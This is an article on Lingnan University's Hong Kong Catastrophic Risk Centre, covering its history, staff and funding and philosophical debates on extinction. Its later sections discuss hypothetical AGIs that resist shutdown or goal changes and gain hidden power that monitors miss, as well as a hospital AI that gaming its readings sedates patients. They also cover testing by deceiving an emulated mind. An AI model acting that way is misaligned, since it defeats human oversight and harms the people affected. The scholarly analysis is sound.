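# The Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre at Lingnan University

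## How the centre began, who works there and how it is funded

The Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre (HKCRC) is a small research centre in the philosophy department of Lingnan University, a publicly funded university in Tuen Mun, Hong Kong. Its fellows write about the ethics and theory of disasters that could harm people everywhere, from pandemics and nuclear war to advanced AI. The department set up the centre in January 2022, and the two have run a master's degree on AI together since 2024.

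A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being across the world. The Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre opens its case for existing with the example of a pandemic. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, such as an asteroid strike large enough to kill everyone. The two differ mostly in whether people can recover. Covid-19 killed millions and did harm on every continent, but it left humanity's long-run prospects roughly unchanged.

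The Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre warns on its home page that humanity can now destroy itself "or at least our long-term potential", a wording that includes disasters people survive. In *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025), Maomei Wang, a philosopher who trained at Lingnan, uses a slightly narrower definition that counts extinction and the permanent collapse of civilisation as existential threats. A permanent worldwide tyranny would arguably fit the wider definition but not Wang's, since civilisation would still be standing.

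### The founding

Lingnan University advertised the centre's first research job, a postdoctoral fellowship, before the centre existed. It posted the advertisement on PhilJobs, a job site for philosophers, on 15 November 2021, with a deadline of 10 December. The fellow would work on the project of a new centre due to launch in January 2022. The basic salary was about HK$390,000 (US$50,000) a year, on a contract of up to two years with no teaching required. The university wanted someone in ethics, and its list of suitable specialisms included catastrophic risk, population ethics (the ethics of how many people there should be, and how well off), health care rationing and climate change. The listed duties included writing about emerging technologies, with AI and biological weapons among the examples the fellow might choose. Andrea Sauchelli, the head of the philosophy department, was the contact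 for questions.

The Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre held its launch on 20 January 2022, at an event it lists as "Is Humanity at a Precipice?" The guest was Toby Ord, then a senior research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who wrote *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk. According to the centre's published programme, the evening was to last ninety minutes, on campus and over Zoom, with a ten-minute welcome, a twenty-minute talk Ord had recorded beforehand, forty minutes of conversation between Ord and Sauchelli, and twenty minutes of questions.

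Sauchelli very probably led the effort to establish the centre from the beginning, having headed the department, handled enquiries about the first job and sat opposite Ord at the launch. However, the centre's own account of its beginnings names no founder. The launch programme listed a welcome from an unnamed "director of the centre", and listed Sauchelli under "Philosophy & HKCRC". Lingnan University's *Research Assistant Professor* advertisement of March 2023 credits the department as a whole with establishing the centre. Lingnan University's *Research Assistant Professor / Postdoctoral Fellow in the Ethics of AI*, from a year later, names Sauchelli as director. It remains unclear where the idea came from and whether anyone outside Lingnan encouraged it.

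### The mission

The Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre aims to study foundational questions about global catastrophic risks, and the ethical and theoretical disputes that particular new technologies raise. It lists climate change, nuclear war, engineered pathogens and "possibly poorly implemented artificial intelligence" as human-made risks, and asteroids, comets and supervolcanic eruptions as natural ones. It qualifies only AI with "possibly", which reads oddly now that the centre's hiring has moved so far towards AI.

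The centre uses Covid-19 to argue for its mission. It says that experts had warned of pandemics for decades and that better-placed decision-makers could have prevented or softened some of the damage, so the world needs rational and ethical discussion of such risks before they arrive. But if governments did little despite decades of warnings, a shortage of research was hardly the main problem, and more papers would not obviously have helped. The better defence of a philosophy centre is that people disagree about how much a small chance of an enormous loss should count, and about what people alive today owe to those who do not yet exist. Philosophers work on those questions, and the answers affect how much a government ought to spend on preparing.

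The centre says it draws on philosophy of mind, population ethics, decision theory, medical ethics, metaethics (the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true), personal identity, and work on well-being, justice and equality. It also hopes to bring in economics, political science, social policy and risk analysis. So far the fellows are philosophers, although some work close to economics or political science.

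### The people

Most HKCRC fellows also hold posts in the philosophy department. In its 2026 staff listing, Lingnan University describes Adam Bradley, James Fanciullo and Adam Gibbons each as an assistant professor of philosophy, a centre fellow and a part-time project supervisor. This overlap makes it hard to separate the centre from the department, and it explains why the fellows publish on luck or aesthetics as well as on catastrophe.

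Lingnan University's *Prof. Andrea Sauchelli* lists a doctorate from the Scuola Normale Superiore in Pisa, on the philosophy of possibility and necessity, and a career at Lingnan since 2009, interrupted by a year in South Korea. Most of the papers it lists concern aesthetics or personal identity, the question of what makes someone the same person over time. Sauchelli came to catastrophic risk partly through the work of Derek Parfit, and edited a volume on Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* in 2020. Parfit's book covers both personal identity and future generations, and much of the modern debate on human extinction goes back to it. Sauchelli has since written on cryonics and other life-suspending technologies in connection with catastrophic risks. Sauchelli was still the centre's director in November 2025, according to Lingnan University's *Research Assistant Professor, Hong Kong Catastrophic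 Risk Centre*.

Of the three fellows listed in 2026, Fanciullo does the work closest to the centre's original theme. The centre gives Fanciullo's interests as happiness and well-being, population ethics and welfare economics, and Fanciullo has published on the value of humanity's survival. Gibbons is a political philosopher who, according to the centre, compares how well different institutions would handle problems such as existential risk. Bradley's background is in the philosophy of mind. Lingnan University lists Bradley's current project as a study of affective experience (roughly, feeling and emotion) and its place in cognition and rationality. Bradley has also written on how people should treat AI systems.

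Jesse Hill and Gary O'Brien were also at Lingnan in 2026. Hill is a research assistant professor, a fixed-term research rank, and the Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre also names Hill as associate director in an undated profile. Hill mainly studies luck and how it affects moral responsibility and knowledge. O'Brien holds the same rank and works on subjects closer to the centre's core. The centre lists O'Brien's interests as longtermism (the view that effects on the far future matter a great deal to what people should do now), population ethics, animal and environmental ethics, and new technology. Lingnan University described O'Brien as a research fellow of the centre in a 2025 advertisement for a funded doctoral place under O'Brien's supervision.

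Adrian Yee was one of the few people at HKCRC whose main field was the philosophy of AI. He worked on machine learning, misinformation and military uses of AI. According to his 2024 CV, he arrived in August 2023 and served as a research fellow and the centre's treasurer, and from November 2023 he also co-directed the new master's degree (Yee, 2024). His later CV says he moved to a tenure-track post at Hong Kong Baptist University in January 2026 (Yee, 2026).

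The record is incomplete for several others. An undated page of the Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre lists Fei Song as a research fellow working on the ethics of risk, moral AI and how people make moral judgments under uncertainty. Her most recent visible link to Lingnan is an April 2025 conference talk, *Risk-weighted Expected Utility Theory and Small Probability and Extreme Stakes*, and it is unclear whether she still holds the fellowship.

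The title of that talk names a central problem in the field. Standard expected utility theory weights each outcome by its probability, so a one-in-a-million chance of disaster gets a weight of one in a million. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory lets a cautious person adjust the probabilities first. Suppose there are only two outcomes, safety and disaster, and the person squares the probability of safety. A 0.999999 chance of safety then counts as about 0.999998, and the weight on disaster doubles to about two in a million. If the disaster is extinction, doubling its weight could be enough to reverse a decision. MINT, an AI ethics research group with which Song is affiliated, says she is building a new form of consequentialism on such theories, so that small probabilities of very large losses get their proper moral weight.

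Wang's position is the least certain. Lingnan University lists Wang's interests as logic, the philosophy of mathematics and formal epistemology, and records a master's thesis completed there in 2020, but gives no current post. Wang is clearly connected to the others, since the acknowledgements of the 2025 paper thank Yee, Bradley, Fanciullo and Hill, and Lingnan paid for its open access. They also thank Daniel Pallies, listed in a profile from the Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre as a fellow working on well-being and moral motivation. The centre also has a profile of André Curtis-Trudel, who studies what scientists can learn from AI and other computational methods. Neither profile is dated, so they show only that Pallies and Curtis-Trudel were fellows at some point.

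### Jobs and money

Neither the centre nor the university has published a budget for HKCRC or named a major donor. The only available evidence is from job advertisements and grant records, which suggest that the centre is funded mainly through its department and its teaching, with some small research grants.

Lingnan at first hoped for outside money. It asked the first fellow to carry out "an extensive mapping" of funding opportunities and to help the director and the other fellows write applications. Eighteen months later, the centre's finances still looked precarious. Lingnan University's *Postdoctoral Fellow (HK Catastrophic Risk Centre)* (2023) offered only a one-year post, to be extended "in case of successful funding". In April 2025, however, Lingnan University's *Research Assistant Professor* advertisement said that the department "provides full support to HKCRC", without giving a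 figure. Most of the support is presumably salaries, since most of the fellows are on the department's staff.

The centre's most recent post, in Lingnan University's *Postdoctoral Fellow* advertisement of February 2026, differs in field and workload from the 2021 job.

| Advertised | Post | Field wanted | Courses a year | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Postdoctoral fellow, centre | Ethics, especially of catastrophic risk | None required | Up to two years |
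| March 2023 | Research assistant professor, department | Ethics of AI and of risk preferred | Two | Three years |
| April 2023 | Postdoctoral fellow, centre | AI, risk, population and environmental ethics | Not given | One year, renewable with funding |
| March 2024 | Two posts, centre | Ethics of AI | One or two | Two to three years |
| April 2025 | Research assistant professor, department | Philosophy of AI or ethics of risk | Three | Up to two years |
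| November 2025 | Research assistant professor, centre | Philosophy of AI or ethics of risk | Three | Up to three years |
| February 2026 | Postdoctoral fellow, centre | Ethics of AI | Two | Three years, in stages |

The 2021 fellowship was a pure research post, and its list of duties mentioned AI only as an example. Later posts focused entirely on AI and included regular teaching. The turning point was 2024, when Lingnan hired for the new master's degree and gave the successful candidates a central role in running it. Student fees may well pay for part of these posts, though that is an inference from the timing and the duties. A fellow who teaches two or three courses and supervises students' final projects has less time to research and write than the 2021 fellow was meant to have.

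Lingnan also expects its recruits to bring in public money. The 2026 fellow must apply to the Hong Kong Research Grants Council, which awards competitive research funding to the territory's universities, and the two advertisements of 2025 included the same requirement. Some of the centre's members already have funding from the council. Hill's project "On Luck" began in January 2025, and Hill's paper *An Account of Luck, Fortune, and Fate* (2026) names the council's General Research Fund as a substantial supporter. Bradley's project on affective experience runs through 2026 and 2027, as does "Population Ethics and Nonhumans", which Lingnan lists as O'Brien's. Of the three projects, only O'Brien's bears directly on questions about humanity's future. The council is funding philosophy projects by the centre's members, not a programme on catastrophic risk.

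Yee's grants give the best idea of the sums involved in work on AI. Lingnan University's *Machine Learning Models of Misinformation and Deceptive Media* lists HK$50,000 from the university's Research Committee for a project that ran from January 2024 to January 2026. The same committee gave another HK$50,000 for a study of automated weapons, according to Lingnan University's *Contemporary Ethical Issues and Catastrophic Risks of Automated Weapons System*. That study was due to run until late December 2026 but ended on 18 December 2025, just before Yee took up the new job. Yee's CV also lists HK$196,055 from the Research Matching Grant Scheme for work on AI and misinformation. The three grants total HK$296,055, about three-quarters of what Lingnan offered its first postdoctoral fellow for one year.

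## Why human extinction would be bad

Most people would call human extinction a terrible loss, but it is hard to say why. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, considers a case in which no new people come into existence and the last generation lives out its natural span, so that humanity is gone by about 2200 without anyone dying early. If this would still be a terrible loss, people's deaths cannot fully explain why extinction would be bad. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023), observes that there is less agreement on why extinction would be a tragedy than on whether it would be one. The survey's possible explanations include perfectionism (roughly, the value of human excellence) and conservatism (roughly, the value of keeping good things that already exist).

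Finneron-Burns (2017) thinks that only the harm to existing people would make extinction wrong. *What's wrong with human extinction?* considers four possible reasons: extinction would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause pain and death, and traumatise those who saw it coming. Finneron-Burns is a contractualist, so she thinks, roughly, that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably object to it on their own behalf. People who never exist cannot object, so only the pain, deaths and trauma count. A quiet extinction that everyone accepted would apparently wrong nobody. Fanciullo and Sauchelli, the two members of the centre who have written most directly on the question, both look for an explanation beyond the harm to existing people.

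### Two rival answers

Fanciullo sorts views about why human extinction would be bad into two groups. On the welfare aggregation view, humanity's future is good only because of the total welfare of the lives in it, so its value depends on how many people there will be and how well their lives will go. On the additional value view, humanity's continued existence has some value beyond that total. Both sides agree that welfare matters, since otherwise a future containing only horrific lives could still be good.

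In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick defends an additional value view. He thinks humanity has "final" value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, as a great work of art or a natural wonder might be. On his view, the right response to something with final value includes being disposed to preserve it, but he allows that this disposition should give way if future lives would be very bad.

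Fanciullo finds a similar view in Samuel Scheffler's 2018 book *Why Worry About Future Generations?* Scheffler thinks that many of our reasons to care about the future come from our attachments, but that others do not. In his view, humanity's own value gives us reason to extend the chain of generations, provided that later generations can flourish.

Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue in a 2020 paper that many people made grave sacrifices for later generations, and that we would wrong those people by letting humanity end, because only future people with lives worth living can make the sacrifices worthwhile. A later reply to Finneron-Burns, who had criticised the argument, states the principle more exactly. If someone makes a great sacrifice beyond the call of duty, reasonably judging that it will enable others to achieve a greater good, then failing to promote that good wrongs the person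 who made the sacrifice. Finneron-Burns doubts that a duty to prevent extinction follows, and Fanciullo finds her critique convincing. Many past sacrifices have arguably achieved their purpose already. For example, if a parent emigrated so that their children could go to school, the sacrifice succeeded when the children graduated.

Anyone who thinks humanity itself has value must also say what humanity is. Finneron-Burns argues in *'Humanity'* (2024) that the answer depends partly on what we value about humans. Replacing humans with wise and happy successors of another kind would be a loss if we value the biological species, but might not be if we value rational thought. Fanciullo avoids the problem by counting humanity as extinct only when neither humans nor beings relevantly like us, including "posthumans" descended from us, could exist.

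### Changing one life at a time

Fanciullo's argument against additional value starts with extreme futures and moves to less extreme ones. In one extreme future, people go on being born indefinitely, but every life is miserable and nothing can ever improve, so extinction would be better. The welfare aggregation view directly implies this. A sensible additional value view also implies it, since otherwise humanity's existence would be worth almost any amount of suffering.

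Now suppose every life is just barely not worth living. Fanciullo expects supporters of additional value to prefer extinction here as well, because they want future people to flourish, or at least to have lives worth living. (If they disagree, Fanciullo can run the same argument from a future bad enough to change their minds.) But if every life is just barely worth living, survival is better, because the lives are slightly good and any additional value adds to that.

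Some philosophers would deny this last claim, because they hold that a life makes the world better only if it is above some "critical level", higher than the point at which it becomes worth living. Fanciullo rejects such theories, partly because they can imply that adding a few bad lives is better than adding many mildly good ones.

A series of mixed futures connects the barely bad future to the barely good one, each differing from its neighbour in a single life. Extinction is better than the barely bad future and worse than the barely good one, so somewhere in the series it must go from being better to being worse. On the welfare aggregation view, this happens where the good and bad lives balance. On an additional value view, humanity's existence counts for something even when welfare adds up to zero, so the change presumably comes closer to the bad end, but it is hard to say how much closer.

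In an example with invented numbers, there are 1,000 future lives, each worth +1 or −1. Humanity's existence adds a further 100, and extinction has a value of zero.

| Good lives | Bad lives | Welfare | Total if the extra value always counts | Total if it counts only when welfare is zero or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | +1,000 | +1,100 | +1,100 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | +100 | +100 |
| 499 | 501 | −2 | +98 | −2 |
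| 460 | 540 | −80 | +20 | −80 |
| 450 | 550 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| 449 | 551 | −102 | −2 | −102 |
| 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 | −900 | −1,000 |

With 460 good lives and 540 bad ones, welfare is −80, but the extra value of 100 raises the total to +20. The future therefore counts as better than extinction even though its lives are bad on balance, and the people living the bad lives suffer for it. At this extra value, the future is better than extinction if it has more than 450 good lives. The threshold would be 495 if the extra value were 10, and 350 if it were 300. Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose among such figures.

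A supporter of additional value could say that it disappears as soon as total welfare falls below zero, so that it never makes up for a net balance of bad lives. The last column follows that rule. Fanciullo replies that the additional value would then hardly matter, because it would change the choice between survival and extinction only when the good and bad lives balance exactly. The supposedly profound value of humanity would then be no greater than the difference between one barely good life and one barely bad one.

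This reply considers only whether survival is better than extinction. It overlooks that the size of the extra value also affects how much people should give up to prevent extinction. Suppose a future with 600 good lives and 400 bad ones has a welfare of 200, and the extra value raises its total to 300. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth 3 units instead of 2, which could justify spending 50% more.

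Supporters of additional value can also argue that some values can't be compared exactly. Parfit gave the example of Einstein and Bach. Neither seems the greater genius, but they don't seem exactly equal either, since one more good paper by Einstein would not have made him the greater genius. Parfit called such pairs "imprecisely equal". Perhaps extinction and a future with slightly negative welfare are imprecisely equal too, because the values of humanity and of individual lives are so different in kind.

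Fanciullo admits that this response is coherent and that some people may find it plausible. But if a future of 1,000 barely bad lives is definitely worse than extinction, the zone of imprecise equality has to end somewhere, and its edge looks as arbitrary as the original tipping point. A supporter could put the edge at the end of the series, so that a single good life among 999 bad ones makes the comparison imprecise. Fanciullo finds it hard to believe that one life could make so much difference.

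Fanciullo accepts that not knowing where a line falls doesn't show that there is no line. In the 2024 paper, Fanciullo claims only that additional value is "axiologically suspect", meaning doubtful as part of what makes outcomes good. Even that may be too strong. The welfare aggregation view looks precise in the table because the example stipulates that a good life is exactly as good as a bad life is bad. For real lives, someone still has to decide how many pleasant lives make up for one life of constant pain, and there is no obvious method for that either.

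### Value with conditions

Fanciullo has since narrowed the criticism considerably. Fanciullo's *Human extinction and conditional value* (published online in October 2025 and in a journal issue in January 2026) distinguishes outright value views from conditional value views. On an outright view, humanity's existence has its extra value however people's lives go, although enough bad lives can outweigh it. On a conditional view, it has the extra value only if some condition holds, such as total welfare not being negative. The last two columns of the table give one example of each.

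Fanciullo now argues that the recent objections to additional value are a problem for outright views, but that many conditional views can avoid them entirely. In 2024 Fanciullo had argued against the kind of conditional view in the table's last column, saying that its extra value would hardly matter. The earlier paper treated the problems with additional value views as a reason to prefer welfare aggregation. If many additional value views avoid those problems, the problems are at most a reason to prefer welfare aggregation to outright views.

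It is also unclear how many philosophers hold an outright view. Scheffler wants later generations to live in conditions that let them flourish, and Kaczmarek and Beard require that their lives be worth living. Frick's view is harder to classify. Frick wrote that if our descendants' lives were not worth living, the reason to ensure humanity's survival would presumably be "outweighed or cancelled". This fits an outright view if the reason is only outweighed, but a conditional view if it is cancelled.

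Fanciullo thinks that there are many kinds of conditional views, each with its own drawbacks, and that all of them still face a challenge. The table shows one serious difficulty. Going from 500 good lives to 499 lowers welfare by 2 but lowers the total by 102, because losing a single life removes all of the extra value. A supporter could avoid this sudden drop by letting the extra value grow gradually as welfare rises above zero. Any particular rate of growth looks arbitrary, but the arbitrariness is less harmful because it no longer affects whether survival is better than extinction.

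A conditional view would be much more convincing if it explained why the condition applies. Kaczmarek and Beard can do this fairly easily. If people made sacrifices so that their descendants could live well, descendants who live badly do not make those sacrifices worthwhile. Frick has a harder task, because a cathedral does not seem to lose its value when its worshippers are unhappy, and it isn't obvious why humanity should be different.

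Owen Clifton, who completed a doctorate at Queen's University in Canada, examines another possible source of extra value in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?* (2025). The idea is that postponing extinction matters because it keeps rational activity going. Clifton starts with two objections to the utilitarian answer, which is close to the welfare aggregation view. The first is that we have reason to make existing people happy, but not to create happy people. The second is that a big enough dystopia can contain more happiness than a utopia. To take invented figures again, a utopia of a billion people with lives worth 90 units each contains 90 billion units, while a dystopia of 100 billion people with lives worth 1 unit each contains 100 billion. A utilitarian should therefore think it worse to lose the dystopia, which seems backwards.

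Clifton then argues that the appeal to rational activity faces similar objections in a more robust form. We have reason to make existing people rational, for instance by educating them, but not to create new people who would be rational. The point about dystopia presumably applies too, since jailers and informers plan and reason as much as anyone.

Clifton's objections are a problem for both sides of Fanciullo's debate. If creating happy people does not make the world better, then adding up happy lives cannot explain why extinction would be bad. This idea also changes the calculation in the table, which lets good lives cancel out bad ones. Someone who thinks that creating happy people adds nothing, but that creating miserable people is bad, would score the future with 460 good lives and 540 bad ones at −540, not −80. Frick discusses a version of the idea, which philosophers call the Intuition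 of Neutrality, alongside the proposal that humanity has final value. That proposal is appealing partly because it could give people who accept the intuition a reason to prevent extinction.

### Love for humanity

*On the love for humanity and future generations* (Sauchelli, 2025) starts from people's attitudes rather than the value of outcomes, and defends a qualified version of the claim that we love humanity. Sauchelli describes a series of possible futures and argues that our reactions to them reveal a direct concern for humanity's survival and flourishing, and therefore for future generations, which we can properly call love. The Hong Kong Research Grants Council funded the work through a project on survival, value and existential risk that Sauchelli led from January 2024 to December 2025. That grant is closer to the centre's original theme than those of Hill, Bradley or O'Brien.

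The best-known scenarios of this kind come from Scheffler's lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), whose title refers to the people who will live after us. In one, you will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. In another, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, humanity has become infertile, but nobody will die early. Scheffler thinks most of us would be deeply distressed in either case and would lose interest in much of what we now do. Few of us would respond by working out whether the lost happiness exceeded the suffering avoided, which is the response the welfare aggregation view might lead one to expect.

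These reactions do not yet show that people love humanity. A cancer researcher might despair at the asteroid because nobody would be left to use the cure, but Sauchelli needs concern for humanity itself, not for a project. A better test would use futures too distant to affect anybody's current projects. Suppose humanity could end peacefully in 10,000 years, flourish long after that, or end on the same date and be replaced by unrelated creatures as numerous and happy as the humans would have been. Someone who prefers a flourishing humanity to the peaceful ending may simply want more happiness. If they also prefer it to the replacement, they seem attached to humanity in particular. A fourth future, in which humanity survives in permanent misery, would separate love from a wish for the species to continue, because people who love something usually want it to do well.

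It is also unclear who "we" are. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* reports that 68.6% of American participants in one study and 69.9% of Chinese participants in another said extinction within the next century would be bad, while 24.9% of the Americans and 21.0% of the Chinese said it would be neither good nor bad. People can think extinction would be bad without loving humanity, so the share who love humanity may be smaller than these majorities.

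Even if nearly everyone loves humanity, it does not automatically follow that anyone has a reason to protect it. People have loved empires and dynasties that did not deserve it. If love gives reasons only when its object is worth loving, then those reasons depend on humanity's worth, and Sauchelli would need something like Frick's final value after all. If love gives reasons by itself, only the people who feel it have those reasons, and they would lose them if they stopped. This second view is more modest, but it still gives those people reasons to protect humanity. A parent's love gives that parent reasons that strangers do not share, and no one thinks they are unreal for that. The second view also avoids most of Fanciullo's argument, which explicitly leaves aside reasons that depend on attachment.

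Appealing to love may even make arbitrary thresholds less of a problem. People who love a dying relative want the relative to live, but not in unbearable pain. Nobody expects the family to name the exact amount of pain at which that wish should change, and their inability to name it hardly shows that their love gives them no reasons.

Sauchelli's step from humanity to future generations is less secure. Someone who loves an orchestra wants it to keep playing well, but may not mind how many players it has or who they are. Similarly, someone who loves humanity could want there to be some flourishing people in the future without wanting there to be more of them, or caring much about any particular one. On the welfare aggregation view, by contrast, twice as many equally good lives would be twice as valuable.

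Axiological pessimism holds that human existence is bad overall for humans because of a form of evil it causes. In *Axiological pessimism, procreation and collective responsibility*, Sauchelli (2025) argues that if this is true, we should stop having children, provided that stopping would not cause more evil of the same kind. This is compatible with the paper on love, published a month later, because Sauchelli argues only for what would follow from pessimism. A pessimist who loved humanity would want it to flourish but believe that it could not, and might let it end for much the same reason that a family agrees to stop a relative's treatment.

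## Power-seeking AI and the moral treatment of AI systems

One much-debated possible cause of human extinction is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that equals or exceeds human ability across a broad range of tasks. Wang doubts the usual argument that AGIs would try to take power from people. Bradley, writing with Bradford Saad of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues that people could do serious wrong to AI systems while trying to make them safe.

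### Would an AGI seek power?

The usual argument starts from the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that capable agents with very different final goals will pursue similar means. Suppose one AGI aims to cure malaria and another aims to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. Both would do better with more computers and money. Both would probably fail if someone switched them off or changed their goals, so both have a reason to prevent that. An AGI could therefore seek power even though nobody designed it to.

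Extinction is still several steps away. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems, whose goals and behaviour accord with what people intend or value, than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
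4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The instrumental convergence thesis mainly supports the premise that misaligned systems will seek power. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six premises has an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all six are true is then about 26%. If the chance for the power-seeking premise falls to 40%, the combined chance falls to about 13%.

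Some researchers have tried to support the thesis with mathematical proofs. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges for such theorems and applies them to a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares and another by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Wang, in *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?*, disputes a more basic assumption about how an AGI would understand the world.

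An agent chooses the means to its goals by predicting their results. It makes those predictions with a world model, an internal representation of how the world works. An AGI would pursue money, for example, only if its world model included money, or something that played the same role, and predicted that having more would help. The means an AGI pursues therefore depend on its world model as well as its goals. Wang thinks many arguments about AI risk rest on the unstated assumption that AGIs will model the world much as humans do.

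Wang argues that without that assumption, it is unclear whether AGIs would seek the kinds of power that the literature usually discusses, or any familiar kind. Wang does not predict that AGIs will be harmless, and warns that AGIs with non-human world models may discover kinds of power that nobody has listed.

Suppose an AGI runs the cranes at a container port, and its world model tracks patterns of tiny delays that no manager has noticed. It might find that it can steer the scheduling software of dozens of other companies by timing these delays. It would then have considerable power over trade, but people checking its bank accounts and network access would see nothing wrong.

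Carlsmith's premise about power-seeking does not require a familiar kind of power. In the invented example, unfamiliar power-seeking could therefore restore some or all of the probability that Wang's first point took away. Wang's argument may change what people should watch for more than how worried they should be.

### Aligning world models

Most work on alignment concerns values. Wang wants researchers to treat "world model alignment" as a core part of the problem too. An agent can have either kind of alignment without the other. A hospital AI system might have the right value, that patients should not suffer, but a world model that equates suffering with whatever the bedside monitors record. It could then sedate patients until the readings looked calm. A skilled con artist, by contrast, understands very well how people see the world but doesn't care what they want.

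Aligning an AGI's world model with ours could not mean copying ours exactly, since human world models differ from each other and contain many mistakes. We would want a medical AGI, for example, to understand disease better than doctors do. Alignment would also have a drawback, because an AGI that modelled the world as humans do would understand the uses of money, weapons and political office, and so the familiar argument that AGI would seek power would apply to it. Its attempts to gain power might at least be easier to recognise.

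The obvious objection to Wang is that an AGI built from a language model may well inherit human concepts, because such models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about people earning money, winning elections and trying to stay alive. Researchers disagree about whether current models have inherited these concepts. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a debate over whether they have mostly memorised their training data, learned a large collection of brittle shortcuts, or developed something like the robust world models that humans seem to use.

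The objection doesn't depend entirely on text. People act on ideas about money, ownership and law, so a system that predicts people well needs something in its world model that functions like those ideas. For example, an alien studying a stock exchange would eventually need something like the idea of a price.

However, learning from humans does not guarantee human concepts. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that image models classify pictures in somewhat non-human ways and can be fooled by images that would not mislead a person. Similarly, a language model might talk sensibly about money in almost every conversation but represent a slightly different concept, and the difference might appear only in unusual situations. The essay adds that image models can still be reliable enough for practical use, and that AI systems with alien motivations might be too, but it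 calls relying on such motivations in smarter-than-human systems extremely dangerous.

The objection is therefore strongest against Wang's doubts about familiar power-seeking, and only for AGIs developed from language models. It is much weaker for an AGI that learned mainly by trial and error in simulations. It also does little to undermine the port example, since an AGI could fully understand money and also notice the delays.

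*Instrumental succession*, a 2026 paper, describes current leading language models as having no fixed final goals and serving their users' passing goals. It argues that people now protect these systems and acquire resources for them, and that the systems will gradually take over both tasks. If so, AI would come to seek familiar forms of power, because people would have handed over tasks that they had defined in human terms. But this description of current models fits a chatbot answering questions better than an agent working alone on a long project, which has to keep a goal for much longer.

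### The case of Emma

Developers try to prevent AI systems from seeking power by testing, monitoring and correcting them. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that this could seriously wrong a system that is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally in their own right. A working paper version appeared in 2024, and *Analytic Philosophy* published the final version online in August 2025.

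Their main example is Emma, a fictional whole-brain emulation, meaning a computer system that reproduces the causal structure of a brain. In 2080 a company called OpenMind builds Emma from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. By then the science of consciousness strongly suggests that a perfect emulation would have the same experiences as a biological person.

Emma runs far faster than a human brain. She goes through the equivalent of several million years of human mental life before her mind works as well as a dreaming or psychotic person's, and about a million more before she can think coherently. OpenMind then tests her in virtual worlds. It often tricks her into thinking she has escaped, and gives her what look like chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tries again. After about ten million subjective years, which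 take just under two calendar years, OpenMind lets customers use her under supervision. It tests copies of her for another ten billion subjective years before the full release, which includes special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this story. To justify aligning a system like Emma, a developer would have to show that each wrong either does not occur or is justified.

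| Possible wrong | What OpenMind does |
|---|---|
| Creation | Makes Emma for its own purposes, knowing that it will harm her |
| Destruction | Deletes many versions of her |
| Infliction of suffering | Makes her anxious or afraid when she has unwanted thoughts |
| Deception | Hides whether she is in a test or the real world |
| Brainwashing | Removes beliefs that conflict with its plans |
| Surveillance | Monitors her thoughts and behaviour, usually without her knowledge |
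| Exploitation | Sells her labour without paying her |
| Confinement | Keeps her in a secure laboratory and virtual worlds |
| Stunting | Limits her abilities, including her ability to improve herself |
| Disenfranchisement | Gives her no vote, property or right to make contracts |

The complaint about creation does not imply that having children is wrong. Parents usually plan to love their child and promote the child's happiness for its own sake. OpenMind creates Emma to be useful, foresees harms far greater than those in a typical human life, and knows these harms will not be mainly for her benefit. It also can't appeal to the importance of parenthood in a good life, because a company has no well-being.

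Deception follows almost directly from the need for safety. A prisoner who wants parole has good reason to behave well whether or not prison has changed them. Similarly, if Emma knows she is being tested, she can behave well until her release and then do as she likes. OpenMind can find out what she would do in the real world only if she believes she is already there. To maintain that belief for millions of years, OpenMind has to lie to her about where she is, which of her relationships are real and how it is treating her.

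OpenMind keeps Emma confined. It eventually tells her what and where she is, and she says she would prefer to leave, but guards and software stop her every attempt. She has committed no crime, and Bradley and Saad think that locking up an innocent person is wrong however pleasant the prison. That seems too strong, since most people accept quarantine for someone with a dangerous infection. But a laboratory that had deliberately infected the patient would be in a poor position to defend the quarantine. When they discuss destroying Emma in self-defence, Bradley and Saad similarly point out that OpenMind created the danger itself.

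Some of the ten wrongs are more closely tied to alignment than others. OpenMind could pay Emma, or refuse to sell her to dictators, without making her less safe, so the story's force comes partly from the company's greed. Bradley and Saad consider destruction, deception, brainwashing, confinement and stunting hard to avoid under any foreseeable approach to aligning systems at least as capable as humans. Those five wrongs are enough to create a serious conflict between safety and decent treatment.

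A developer that dealt with all ten wrongs would still have to show that there are no other serious wrongs, which Bradley and Saad call the moral meta-challenge. Emma's strange history might leave her open to forms of suffering that humans cannot imagine. Such suffering is harder to rule out in systems less like us, although they are also less likely to suffer in the ways we know. Wang's argument also supports caution about unfamiliar minds, because people may not recognise the kinds of power they seek.

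### Objections

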